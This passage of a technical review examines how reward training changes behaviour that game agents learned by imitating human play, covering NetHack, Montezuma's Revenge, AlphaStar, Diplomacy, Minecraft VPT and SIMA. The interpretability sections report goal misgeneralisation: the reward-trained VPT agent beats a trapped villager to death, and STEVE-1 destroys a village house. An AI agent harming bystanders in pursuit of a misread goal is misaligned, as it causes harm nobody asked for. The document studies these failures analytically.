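Kickstarting failed completely in two settings with a state coverage gap, where pretraining had covered only the later part of the task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a platform game set in a series of rooms full of traps, the team pretrained an agent by reinforcement learning from the seventh room onwards and then made it play from the first. In the other setting, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push an object around a wall in one episode. The pretrained policy could always do the last two tasks but had never attempted the first two.

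A kickstarting penalty applies in every situation the agent reaches, and early in training these are situations the pretrained policy never saw. The policy's action probabilities there reflect no knowledge of the task, so the penalty pulls the agent towards more or less arbitrary actions and makes it harder to get through the early part of the task. Replay avoids this problem because it compares the two policies only in situations where the pretrained one is competent, which leaves the agent free to learn new behaviour elsewhere. NetHack was different because AutoAscend's games had covered the first level thoroughly, so the clone's behaviour there was worth copying.

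In *Montezuma's Revenge*, plain fine-tuning sharply reduced the agent's success in the seventh room. Success began to recover after about 20 million steps, when the agent reached that room on its own, but never fully. With replay, success in the room stayed close to the original level throughout, and the agent's overall score was higher. However, when pretraining started from room 14, replay did not prevent the initial drop, though it still gave a better score than plain fine-tuning.

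On the robot tasks, replay led to an agent that completed all four stages 80% of the time. Plain fine-tuning did no better than starting from random weights, so the agent got nothing out of its pretraining. Wołczyk and colleagues then varied the task to find out when this happens:

- When the familiar tasks came at the start of the sequence, the agent did not forget them, and plain fine-tuning worked as well as the retention methods.
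- The more unfamiliar tasks came first, the less the agent benefited from pretraining. On a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from random weights and 1 means succeeding from the outset, plain fine-tuning scored about 0.18 on the wall-pushing task after one unfamiliar task and 0.00 after four. Replay scored 0.93 and 0.97.
- When the early tasks were the same as the later ones except for a constant added to every observation, a shift of 0.01 caused no forgetting, 0.1 caused some, and 1 caused total forgetting.
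- Larger networks did not reliably forget less.

An agent is unlikely to lose a skill by accident if it practises that skill from the start of training. In Minecraft, chopping trees is such a skill, because every reward depends on logs. The agent is much more likely to lose its ability to smelt and to search for diamonds.

A retention penalty can also stop the agent from improving where the pretrained policy is poor, and Wołczyk and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell in advance where that is. They did not test networks with more than a billion parameters or methods that fine-tune only some of the weights.

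### A relearned skill is not the old one

On the robot tasks, an agent trained with plain fine-tuning eventually learned to push the object around the wall again. To find out whether the old skill had come back, Wołczyk and colleagues recorded the pretrained policy doing the task and calculated how probable its movements were under the fine-tuned policy. After 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, some of these movements were still likely, but the agent's success rate had fallen to zero. After 500,000 steps, all of them were unlikely. When the agent succeeded again, the probabilities rose but did not return to their original values.

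The network's internal activity changed in a similar way. As the agent relearned the tasks, activity in the early layers became more like that of the pretrained network, while the later layers of the policy stayed different. The team concludes that the agent had found a new solution. The probabilities alone wouldn't be enough to show this, because with continuous movements a slight difference in how an arm moves can lower them greatly. But together with the change in the later layers, they are good evidence for the team's conclusion.

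Before fine-tuning, the policy always succeeded at this task, so the reward gave the agent no reason to do it differently. The agent lost its old method because it was learning to use a hammer. A reward-tuned game agent could likewise do something players do, such as mining a tunnel, without having kept the habit it learned from them. This evidence comes only from the robot tasks, which used small networks. Wołczyk and colleagues didn't make the same comparison in NetHack.

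Some of what the network knew remained useful. In one variation, the team reset the last layer before fine-tuning, which made the agent's behaviour random but kept the features it computed from its observations. Agents with a retention method still learned faster than a new network, though plain fine-tuning eventually caught up with them. The Minecraft agent that Cai and colleagues trained also kept some useful knowledge, since it could still locate objects.

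### Starting from human play is not enough

In games with opponents or partners, researchers have compared the value of starting from human play with the value of staying close to it. DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a real-time game in which each side gathers resources, builds an army and fights. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained it to imitate 971,000 recorded games from the top 22% of players, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a league of other agents. According to DeepMind (2019), those agents had also all begun by imitating people. A KL penalty kept each agent close to its imitation policy throughout. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, describe VPT as extending this approach to web-scale data.

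Besides the penalty, AlphaStar used strategies from human games. Vinyals and colleagues summarized each game, including the first 20 buildings and units the player made. They gave the agent such a summary as an extra input and rewarded it for following the strategy. They measured what each use of human data added in a smaller set of runs, on one map with one of the game's three factions. The ratings are on an Elo scale, where higher means stronger. A bot that never acts scores 0 and the game's built-in Elite bot scores 603.

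| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

Reinforcement learning without the penalty added 84 points to imitation, and the penalty added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration. An agent that fights well with ground units will lose more games when it first tries aircraft, so ordinary reward training teaches it to stop building them before it learns to use them well. Human players build both, so the penalty keeps the agent building aircraft.

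Unlike on the robot tasks, where the agent lost skills it was not using, here the agent uses the rare strategy badly, and reward training suppresses it. The ratings can't separate the two causes. The full training loss also includes an entropy bonus, so if the run without the penalty kept that bonus, the penalty did more than keep the agent's choices random.

The board game Diplomacy shows more clearly how human habits disappear. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and all reveal their orders at the same time. Players need one another's help to advance, but in the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to imitate human play from more than 150,000 games, then trained it further by self-play, against copies of itself. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues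 (2022) report in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play made this agent stronger against other self-play agents but weaker against agents that imitate people.

Bakhtin and colleagues compared several agents by having them play with a varied population of other agents. If all seven players were equally strong, each would score about 14%.

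| Agent | Human data in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, with changes to the policy kept out of self-play | 20% |
| Diplodocus-High | KL penalty towards a human-imitation policy | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same penalty, much weaker for some simulated players | 29% |

The standard error is about one percentage point, so starting from human play gave DNVI at most a small advantage over DORA. The team also measured how often each agent's most likely move matched the human player's move in about 630 games held out from training. DNVI started as an imitator of human play, but it matched human moves less often as self-play went on. Diplodocus-High became much stronger while still predicting human moves well.

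Copies of the same agent need only coordinate with one another, and many conventions for signalling an alliance would serve them equally well. Self-play therefore doesn't favour either keeping or dropping the conventions people use, and without a penalty for departing from them, the agents drift away from them. DORA, which never learned the human conventions, came 32nd out of 43 in a tournament with people, and an expert who reviewed its games thought it misjudged what humans were likely to do.

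### How strong the anchor should be

On each turn, Diplodocus searches for a policy π that maximises

expected score − ρ · KL(π, τ)

where τ is the policy cloned from human games and ρ is the penalty weight. (Bakhtin and colleagues write it as λ.) The trained policy comes first in this divergence, so once the search has settled, the trained-first solution applies, with the human policy as the prior and the expected score as the reward. Suppose people give a familiar order 99% of the time and an unusual one 1% of the time, and the unusual one would raise the expected score by one percentage point. For the range of weights that the team used, the familiar order keeps these shares:

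| ρ | Share of the familiar order |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.9% |
| 0.01 | 97.3% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% |
| 0.0001 | almost none |

The switch from human habit to calculation is therefore abrupt, and where it falls depends on how much is at stake in the move.

Bakhtin and colleagues use a range of weights to represent different types of player, from those who play by habit to those who calculate. Diplodocus uses this mixture to predict its opponents but chooses its own moves with a weight of 0.0001, so human habits hardly constrain its own play. On the first turn, it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like those of people. Its training still limits its choices because the search considers at most 30 moves per player, drawn from those to which its trained policy assigns high probability.

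In the tournament, 62 people played 200 games, each with six people and one agent. Diplodocus-High averaged 27% and ranked first, and Diplodocus-Low averaged 26% and ranked third. The standard errors were about four percentage points, and the team cautions that these results don't prove either agent is better than the best humans.

Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High showed little of the tradeoff expected from a stronger anchor, which in principle gives up reward for more human-like play. For the type of player with the weaker anchor, Diplodocus-Low trained with a weight of 0.0001 and Diplodocus-High with 0.01, yet the two agents scored about the same. Three expert players who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which disagreed. One considered Diplodocus-High more human-like and Diplodocus-Low stronger, another preferred Diplodocus-High on both counts, and the third preferred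 Diplodocus-Low on both. The agents were probably similar because they used the same weight when choosing their moves in these games and differed only in training.

One Diplomacy agent was trained against opponents that imitated people, with nothing to keep its own play close to human play. It scored 18% against the population and 23% in the tournament, and two of the three experts described its cooperation as poor. Good moves in Diplomacy depend on what people expect, so playing like a person is itself a way to earn reward. VPT trains alone in Minecraft, where human habits help only if they are an efficient way to get the items.

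AlphaStar seems to have kept a human habit even though dropping it might have won more games. Its interface lets it select units anywhere on the map more flexibly than a person can, and target places outside its camera view more accurately. Vinyals and colleagues say that the agent doesn't seem to exploit these abilities, which they attribute to its human prior. If they are right, the habit lasted through 44 days of training to win. They base this explanation on how the agent plays, including a professional player's judgement, and did not test it by removing the prior.

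Over the same training period, the mix of units in the league's armies shifted, and AlphaStar went from beating 84% of ranked players to beating 99.8%.

### Choosing one of the things players do

Jelley and colleagues tried to make an agent prefer one of several behaviours that human players show. They used *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat game for consoles, in which players start each match on a small island and run to one of three jumppads that launch them towards the main island. The agent learned from 9,875 hours of human play, taking screen images as input and producing gamepad actions as output. In 1,000 attempts, this base agent reached a jumppad 56% of the time, most often the middle one, as people do. An agent acting at random never reached one.

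The team then trained the agent to imitate 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad. Afterward, it reached a jumppad 89% of the time and used all three about equally. An agent trained only on the 300 runs failed about twice as often and was worse at recovering after it strayed off course.

The team steered the agent to a particular jumppad by training a reward model, a network that learns from pairs of attempts to predict which one the designer would prefer. They used a simple rule in place of the designer's judgments. It ranked reaching the chosen jumppad first and reaching another second, and it favored faster runs. The reward model was built on the agent's own network and needed only about 100 comparisons for its predictions to match the rule more than 90% of the time. The team then used reinforcement learning to train only the agent's last layer for 9,600 attempts, about a day of play.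 They found a KL penalty unnecessary, probably because they trained only that layer.

The agent learned to choose the left jumppad consistently, but reached only about 40% success when trained for the same time towards the right one, though that task seemed no harder. The team traced the difference to where the agent started. Of the runs in which the agent had reached the right jumppad before reward training, only 1% began at the two starting points on the right-hand side. This means fewer than one in a hundred attempts from those points succeeded, so the agent almost never received a reward to learn from there. A final success rate of 40% would fit an agent that had learned to go right from most of the left-hand starts but hardly any of the right-hand ones.

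Training worked more evenly for the two sides when it started from the base agent, although the final success rate was lower. So the brief cloning on 300 runs had probably made the agent more reliable overall but one route rare, much as cloning house-builders may have made VPT less likely to smelt iron. To correct this, the team trained the agent to imitate the 20% of its own attempts that the reward model scored highest, before reinforcement learning. That made the rare route more common, and the agent then learned to go right within the same training budget.

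This evidence suggests that training selected an existing behaviour and made it reliable, rather than creating a new one. Both people and the base agent used all three jumppads, and the speed of learning depended on how often the agent already took the desired route. The layers below the last one also stayed as pretraining and cloning had left them.

The experiment doesn't show that the preference could override a strong habit, because players often chose each of the jumppads. A preference for staying on the starting island, or for a route that no player takes, would have been a harder test. Jelley and colleagues also don't report whether an agent trained to go left could quickly learn to go right again, which would show whether it had retained the other routes.

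## Tests and internal analysis of the finished Minecraft agents

When other researchers gave the cloned and reward-trained versions of VPT the same tasks, the reward-trained agent explored less than the cloned model it started from and tended to look for a tree first, whatever its surroundings. Researchers have also examined the reward-trained agent's network and placed the agent in unusual scenes, where it sometimes misbehaves. They did not test the cloned model in those scenes, so it is hard to tell which habits came from players.

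### Whether reward training narrowed the prior

*GROOT* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared finished Minecraft agents on SkillForge, a set of 30 tasks in six groups: collecting, exploring, crafting, using tools, surviving and building. Each task starts with the agent ready to begin, for example on a plain with a bed in its hand. Each agent produced ten 30-second videos per task, and three experienced players did the same tasks. Judges then picked the better video in each pair, using criteria written for that task. In the bed task, sleeping in the bed ranked highest, placing it came second, and running away ranked lowest.

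After 1,500 comparisons, the team calculated ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft developed for matching players of online games. Elo ratings gave the same order.

| Agent | Instruction | TrueSkill rating |
|---|---|---|
| Human players | Task description | 34.2 |
| GROOT | Video of the task | 29.1 |
| STEVE-1 | Short clip | 25.8 |
| STEVE-1 | Text | 24.6 |
| VPT, early-game model | None | 22.2 |
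| VPT, foundation model | None | 20.7 |
| VPT, reward-trained | None | 19.2 |

The team was rating its own agent, GROOT, but had no obvious reason to favor one VPT checkpoint over another. Each rating has a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.0. Under TrueSkill's default settings, the early-game model's lead over the reward-trained model corresponds to winning about 69% of comparisons. The gap between the foundation and reward-trained models is small enough that it could be due to chance.

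VPT takes no instructions, so the judges rated what each version does by default when it is holding a bed. Cai and colleagues report that the early-game model did better at exploring, which they attribute to the exploration in its training videos. They give no separate scores for this, and with seven entrants and 30 tasks, each pair was probably compared only two or three times per task. They also observed that the reward-trained agent always started by looking for trees, and concluded that it had lost the ability to do most things unrelated to diamonds. The test can't show this, because an agent that spends its 30 seconds walking to a tree gets a low mark for sleeping even if it could still use a bed.

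*MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a later comparison by the same research group, ran each agent 30 times on each of 35 tasks. GPT-4o, a model that accepts images and text, scored the agent's progress from 0 to 1 using one frame in every 30. Its scores correlated well with those of human players (0.78). The averages below are calculated from the individual task scores, because some of the category averages in the paper don't match them.

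| Tasks | Early-game model | Reward-trained model | STEVE-1 with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Tool use | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Crafting | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Mining | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Combat | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| Building | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Several steps combined | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| All 35 tasks | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The reward-trained agent did worse than the early-game model on every navigation and combat task, which supports the earlier finding about exploration. But it did better on four of the five crafting tasks, including making a cake and a clock, neither of which was rewarded in training. Overall, the two models performed about equally well. Reward training therefore seems to have shifted the agent's default behaviour from travelling and fighting towards crafting, rather than simply narrowing it. The crafting gain is less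 certain than the navigation loss, because GPT-4o's judgements matched those of human judges least often on crafting tasks.

The reward-trained agent also did worse than the early-game model at mining diamond ore, scoring 0.15 to the early-game model's 0.30, although its training had rewarded it for finding diamonds. For iron ore, it scored 0.05 and the early-game model 0.15. In these tasks, the agent starts with what it needs, such as an iron pickaxe and ore nearby. When the task was to mine a diamond starting from nothing, the reward-trained agent scored 0.50 and the early-game model 0.30.

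The most likely explanation is the trip to the trees that Cai and colleagues noticed. The agent began every episode of reward training with empty hands, so it had no practice at starting with an iron pickaxe. If this is right, its opening routine now makes it miss the items it was trained to obtain. The routine is also not a plain copy of what players do in that situation, since a player holding an iron pickaxe beside diamond ore would be unlikely to go and chop a tree. But players do chop trees when they start a new world, so reward training may have led the agent to apply a sensible habit too widely.

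### Unrequested behaviour in agents that follow goals

In the 35-task comparison, STEVE-1 received text instructions but scored lower than the uninstructed early-game model on 12 tasks. When instructed to sleep in a bed, for example, it scored 0.10, while the early-game model scored 0.45. STEVE-1 can't simply have reverted to VPT's behaviour on this task, because that would have scored higher. More likely, the text produced a poor goal or fine-tuning weakened that behaviour.

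GROOT, by comparison, learned to follow goals from the start, instead of having that ability added to a finished policy. Cai and colleagues trained it on the contractors' recordings, with a video encoder that turns a demonstration into a goal. In some tasks, such as making obsidian from water and lava, it still did some travelling that the demonstration didn't call for, which the team considers a bias from training.

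To reduce the agent's tendency to travel, the team ran the policy twice at every step, once with the demonstration and once with a video of someone travelling freely. They then used the guidance formula from STEVE-1 to push the action probabilities away from travelling. With λ = 1.5, success improved on four tasks, including making obsidian and building a snow golem. Because suppressing this habit helped, the result is fairly direct evidence that the agent retained behaviour from its earlier training.

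STEVE-1 works best with a guidance strength (λ) of about 6.5. Cai and colleagues suspect that VPT, which learned without goals, blends many players' behaviour, so a goal added later needs more amplification. STEVE-1's value is not strictly comparable with GROOT's, because GROOT's guidance works against travelling in particular, not against goal-free behaviour in general.

Surroundings can also distract a goal-following agent. GROOT's score for sleeping in a bed fell from 0.85 to 0.50 when Zheng and colleagues moved the agent and the bed from an open plain into a house. The agent sometimes left the house or used a chest instead of the bed. Players often open chests in houses, so using the chest could be a habit from pretraining, though the agent may also have mistaken the chest for the bed.

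### A tree, a diamond and some spare logs

Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied the reward-trained VPT agent more closely in *Interpretability in Action*. The agent normally walks to the nearest tree, chops four logs, and starts crafting tools. The team changed the start of the episode to see whether the agent would depart from this routine, and presented the results as anecdotes.

In one scene, the agent started with an iron pickaxe in front of a tree and a block of diamond ore. A diamond earns about 20 times as much reward as a log. The agent went to the tree in the first run and to the diamond in the second. With only two runs, the true rate of choosing the tree could be anywhere between about 1% and 99%.

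Going to the tree first also takes the agent only a few seconds, and the diamond will still be there afterwards. Reward training gives an agent little reason to change the order of two tasks if it can do both. The routine would directly conflict with the reward if the diamond disappeared whenever the agent attacked the tree.

In another test, the team gave the agent enough logs for a crafting table. It ran around for a while, opened its inventory, picked up the logs with the mouse, dropped them and went off to chop trees. This happened on the first try, before the team had started recording, and they had to run more than 500 further episodes to see it again. In most of the other episodes, the agent used the logs for crafting and carried on with the task.

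The behaviour therefore occurs perhaps once in 500 episodes, but anyone who had seen only the first episode would have thought it typical. Chopping more trees was reasonable, because the agent could earn rewards for up to eight logs, but dropping the logs it already had was a mistake. A policy that picks actions at random twenty times a second will occasionally do something like this, so the behaviour is poor evidence of a strong habit.

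### The villager under the leaves

Jucys and colleagues suspected that the agent recognised trees by superficial features and looked for something it might mistake for one. In ordinary villages, it sometimes attacked a villager (a computer-controlled character) standing under leaves, but lost interest when the villager ran away. The team then replaced a tree's trunk with a villager in brown clothes and trapped him there with four invisible blocks. In about 30% of episodes, the agent punched him to death, which takes around 20 punches.

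When the team placed one trapped villager on each side of the agent, it went to the left one in about half of roughly 100 runs and to the right one in most of the others. In several runs, it ran to some trees farther away instead. In one run, it turned around and went away.

Other observations suggest that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree. It normally opens its inventory after chopping, and in one episode it did the same after attacking the villager, although it had collected nothing. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the network's output, suggest that from a distance the agent relies more on a tree's leaves than on its trunk, though the team warns that such maps have many known problems. The team's pictures of activity in the image-processing layers also show no clear boundary between the villager and the tree.

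Killing a villager earns no reward, and the agent wasn't told to do it. The killing is an example of goal misgeneralisation, like STEVE-1's attacks on the wrong animals. The evidence doesn't show which stage of training caused the confusion. The network may have learned to treat leaves as the sign of a tree while imitating players, or during reward training, when nearly every reward depended on finding wood.

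Running the cloned models in the same scene would help show whether the attack on the villager came from pretraining or reward training, but Jucys and colleagues did not run the foundation model or the early-game model in any of their scenes. If the early-game model attacked the villager as readily as it attacked a real tree in the same spot, pretraining would be the likely source. If it attacked the tree but not the villager, the likely source would be reward training. The comparison with a real tree is needed because a cloned model might kill fewer villagers simply by chopping less.

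The experiment would need little computing time. About 300 runs per model would be enough to distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 20%. A run takes roughly 15 minutes of processor time, so 300 would take about 75 hours for each model.

In a brief trial, Jucys and colleagues also told STEVE-1 to chop trees near a village, and it ran to a house and spent several minutes destroying it. They infer that such behaviour may be common among agents of this kind. However, village houses often contain logs, so the agent may have been collecting wood as told. The trial also doesn't show that the habit came from pretraining. STEVE-1's starting checkpoint may already have been through reward training, although Cai and colleagues identify it as the early-game model.

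The team examined one checkpoint and compares itself to "a behavioral biology lab with a single rat". A network trained the same way from different random starting weights might play Minecraft equally well but leave the villager alone.

### A memory of six seconds

VPT's network can use the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, of play, but the agent takes three to ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe when it succeeds. To find out how it keeps track of the task, Jucys and colleagues examined its 64 attention heads, the parts of the network that set how much weight each earlier frame gets. The heads are divided among four layers.

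Together, the heads always give weight to the last three or four frames and to a few earlier key frames, such as those showing a block of dirt or cobblestone breaking or the message that appears when the agent makes a stone pickaxe. The team suggests that the network uses the recent frames to identify what the agent is doing and the key frames to identify which stage it has reached, but calls this speculative.

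They also erased the agent's memory at every frame. The agent could then barely reach a tree and chop a single log, and it never crafted anything. In another memory test, they replaced 128 frames with solid red while the agent was facing a tree. When the normal picture came back, the probability of attacking returned to nearly 100% within a few frames, but the probabilities for moving the camera took much longer to recover.

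A few frames of a nearby tree are therefore enough to start the agent chopping, whatever came before. This may partly explain why it looks for trees in so many tasks that don't call for it. The agent has no memory of how an episode began, so only the screen and the last few seconds can indicate how far the game has progressed. If these don't resemble a later stage of its usual sequence, it may act as though the game has just started.

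The attention patterns alone aren't enough to determine whether the network learned them from players or from rewards. VPT checkpoints of the same size share an architecture, so researchers could compare them head by head. One head gives weight to every fourth frame even when the input is the same image repeated 1,000 times, so that pattern comes from the network rather than from events in the game. If the same head does this in the early-game model, the pattern was there before reward training.

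### Removing parts of the network

The reward-trained agent can also still chop when individual parts of its network are disabled. In *Mining the Diamond Miner*, Joseph, Zholus and colleagues (2023) found an attention head that strongly affects whether the agent favours attacking. Replacing the head's output with its average value hardly changed the agent's performance.

Jucys and colleagues worked at a finer scale. They recorded 300 frames in which the agent punched a villager and then looked up to chop the logs above him. For each frame, they set the network's 8,192 attention outputs to zero one at a time and recalculated the probability of attacking. In the first layer, the outputs with the largest effect belonged to the head that the earlier study had found. Removing an output made a visible difference only when the probability of attacking was not already close to 0% or 100%.

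Arithmetic probably explains part of this. Suppose that removing an output divides the odds of attacking by 2.7. A probability of 50% would fall to 27%, but one of 99.99% would fall only to 99.97%, although the effect inside the network is the same size. The team argues that this isn't the whole explanation, because they saw nearly the same pattern with the logarithms of the probabilities. But the logarithm also barely changes when a probability is close to 100%. Comparing the odds would show whether the outputs really have less influence when the agent is certain. The experiment also removed only one output at a time, and if several support the same habit, the others might make up for the missing one.

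A log takes 60 consecutive attacks, so any policy that chops wood reliably must be almost certain to attack at every step. With a 99% probability of attacking at each step, the agent would complete all 60 only 55% of the time, compared with 99.4% of the time at 99.99%. This is true whether the policy learned to chop from players holding down a mouse button or from rewards, so the agent's high probability of attacking a tree isn't evidence of an unusually hard-to-change habit either.

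Jucys and colleagues used this certainty to try to stop the attacks on villagers, blocking every attack to which the network gave a probability below 99%. The agent then left the trapped villager alone and stopped hitting the air as it ran. It still chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but it got stuck when it tried to dig down through grass and couldn't finish its task. Some of the attacks it needed for digging evidently also fell below 99%, so the cut-off blocked them along with the unwanted ones. The team describes the experiment as preliminary.

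Changing the network's internal activity gave researchers more direct control over the agent. They recorded the activity in an early layer while the agent faced a tree, subtracted the activity recorded in an empty field, and added three times the difference as the agent played. The agent then kept punching the air even with no trees around. When they subtracted the difference instead, the agent didn't punch a tree right in front of it. Subtraction can therefore override the chopping habit without any training, at least temporarily. But adding the difference also left the agent unable to do tasks it could do before, so the intervention disturbed much more than the chopping habit.

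More recent internal analyses of agents mainly concern robots. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) looks for meaningful features inside policies that turn images and instructions into robot movements. It cites several other studies from 2025 and 2026 that find such features or use them to steer a robot. Similar work on game-trained policies is hard to find, although the VPT checkpoints would suit it well.

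### Covered or removed

If the reward-trained agent no longer does something that the cloned model did, the ability may still be in its network. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, using small networks with simple abilities that they could test exactly.

One network learned to count letters in a string. In pretraining, almost all the questions were about the letter a, and only one in a thousand was about b. In fine-tuning, all the questions were about b. In some versions, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

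After fine-tuning, the network did badly when asked to count a's. But when the learning rate had been low, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the network worse at the new task. The team could also still read the number of a's from the network's intermediate activity with a simple linear classifier. They call the added part a wrapper, a small change on top of an old ability that remains intact, which is how a redirected or overridden habit would look inside a network.

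Brief retraining gave similar results. The team trained small language models to write stories with features such as a plot twist, then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Two of the fine-tuned versions wrote twists 12% of the time, as did a model that had never seen any in pretraining. After 30 steps of training on twists, those two versions reached 44% and 56%, while the other model reached 31%. The samples may have been very small, since nearly all reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. The training loss is better evidence, and it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

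Fine-tuning damaged the old ability in one case, when the learning rate was higher (a tenth of the pretraining rate) and pretraining had included few questions about the new letter. The classifier then read the old count less accurately.

These results make it more plausible that the reward-trained VPT agent can still do things it no longer does by default. But Jain and colleagues trained their networks on correct answers for about 10,000 steps, whereas VPT had 1.4 million episodes of reward training. Wołczyk and colleagues also found that a simulated robot relearned a lost task in a new way. The equivalent test for VPT would be to briefly train the reward-trained agent to imitate ordinary play. If it resumed exploring and using beds within a few updates, much sooner than it learned behaviour that never appears in the videos, then reward training had probably suppressed those habits without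 removing them.

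## Developers' reports on agents trained across many games

Larger agents that learn from many games also favour familiar behaviour, but the reports come from the agents' own developers, who have mostly measured whether the agents complete tasks rather than which habits remain. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) compares DeepMind's agent SIMA with a version that never received instructions. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes DeepMind's successor to that agent, built on the language model Gemini. *Game-TARS* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance, describes a model that tended to press the keys it knew even when its instructions named others. Tang and colleagues tested their Minecraft agent, HiSTEVE, before and after reinforcement learning.

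| Agent | Goal removed | Goal conflicts with habit | Before and after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA | A separate agent trained without instructions | Some tests include distracting objects or a change of instruction, without separate scores | No reinforcement learning |
| SIMA 2 | Not among its main comparisons | Some tests limit what the agent may do after finishing, without separate scores | On coding, maths and science questions, not on play |
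| Game-TARS | No | The developers describe the conflict and a remedy but don't measure either | No |
| HiSTEVE | No | No | Yes, as success rates in Minecraft |

### What habit achieves without instructions

SIMA learned by imitating people in research environments and in commercial games such as *No Man's Sky*, a survival game set on computer-generated planets. It sees the screen, reads a short instruction and controls the keyboard and mouse. In some of the recordings it learned from, one person told another what to do. Such recordings can show a player following an instruction to do something they would not otherwise have done, which VPT's captioned videos lacked.

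An agent can appear to follow an instruction when it is only doing the obvious thing. Abi Raad and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, and may cut the carrot whatever the instruction. They recommend testing several instructions from the same starting point. If there are four instructions and an agent can carry out only one per episode, an agent that ignores them succeeds at most a quarter of the time on average. In their own tests, touching the wrong object in many of the research tasks ended the episode as a failure, and the people who judged videos of the commercial games failed any agent that did something irrelevant first.

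To find out how much an agent could achieve by habit alone, the team trained one with no text input. On a set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 34% for SIMA and 60% for experienced human players. It also did significantly worse than SIMA in all seven environments where the team compared them, although the team trained it only once and SIMA three times.

The 11% measures how often default play happens to match the instruction. Players constantly do some of the tasks, such as walking forward. The two agents may have succeeded at different tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of SIMA's successes came from habit. It also doesn't show how many of SIMA's failures came from habit, because an agent that wanders off to scan animals when told to mine oxygen and one that finds the oxygen but aims badly both count as failures.

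The comparison also does not show what SIMA does without an instruction, because the agent without text is a different network, which learned an average over players' aims, as VPT did. SIMA can run without an instruction, since it uses the same guidance method as STEVE-1, but Abi Raad and colleagues give no success rates for that mode.

Human players also failed some of the tasks because of their habits. When told to recharge the mining beam, some first opened the starship menu, and when told to mine oxygen, some switched to analysis mode after scanning. An agent that copied these players perfectly would take the same extra steps, and the judges would mark it down for them.

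Without guidance, SIMA did noticeably worse in the three research environments where the team tested this, but it still clearly outperformed the agent without text. STEVE-1, by contrast, often ignored its goal without guidance. The explanation GROOT's developers suggested for STEVE-1's greater need for guidance may also apply here, since SIMA's policy had instructions throughout its gameplay training. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the pattern suggests that a policy's default behavior is easier to redirect if the policy never learned to play without a goal.

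The team also trained agents on all but one environment and tested them on the one left out. These agents almost always did better than the agent without text. They could follow general instructions such as going down a hill, and they could pick up objects in an unfamiliar game because most games use the left mouse button for this. The habit of pressing that button would hinder them in a game that used another control.

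### A language model that learns to play

SIMA 2 starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Gemini. The SIMA Team first trained it to produce keyboard and mouse actions, using human play mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data. They also used a small dataset to teach it to combine actions with reasoning and conversation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for completing tasks and for correctly answering questions about what it saw. For some tasks, they added rewards meant to make the agent follow instructions more closely.

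The last of these stages, reinforcement learning, could show whether rewards weaken gameplay habits, but the team compared only Gemini's older abilities before and after it. The table gives the change relative to the original Gemini model's score.

| Test | After imitation | After imitation and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Maths | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

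*SIMA 2* calls these losses minor, but the maths score fell by a quarter. The team considers the ordinary Gemini data crucial for preserving the model's knowledge, and that data works much like the replay that limited forgetting in NetHack. Most of the loss came from imitation. Reinforcement learning lowered two of the scores by a few more points and partly restored the third. The scores measure the language model's knowledge, but not the habits that SIMA 2 learned from players.

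Without training on gameplay, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks in the training environments and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. Nearly all of SIMA 2's ability to control a game therefore depends on its later training. But SIMA 2 also succeeded in 26 of 50 categories of task in Minecraft, a game it never trained on, while SIMA succeeded in two. The SIMA Team attributes much of this success to Gemini's knowledge of the game. When SIMA 2 mines coal in Minecraft, it may be applying a habit from another survival game, something Gemini learned from text and pictures, or both.

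For comparison, people who had never played Minecraft tried 16 of the tasks and succeeded about 19% of the time. In *ASKA*, a survival game that was also new to SIMA 2, people new to the game succeeded at about 32% of 25 tasks. The people tended to run out of time, while the agents failed because they explored poorly. The agents may have been following routines from familiar games, or they may equally have had no good way to search.

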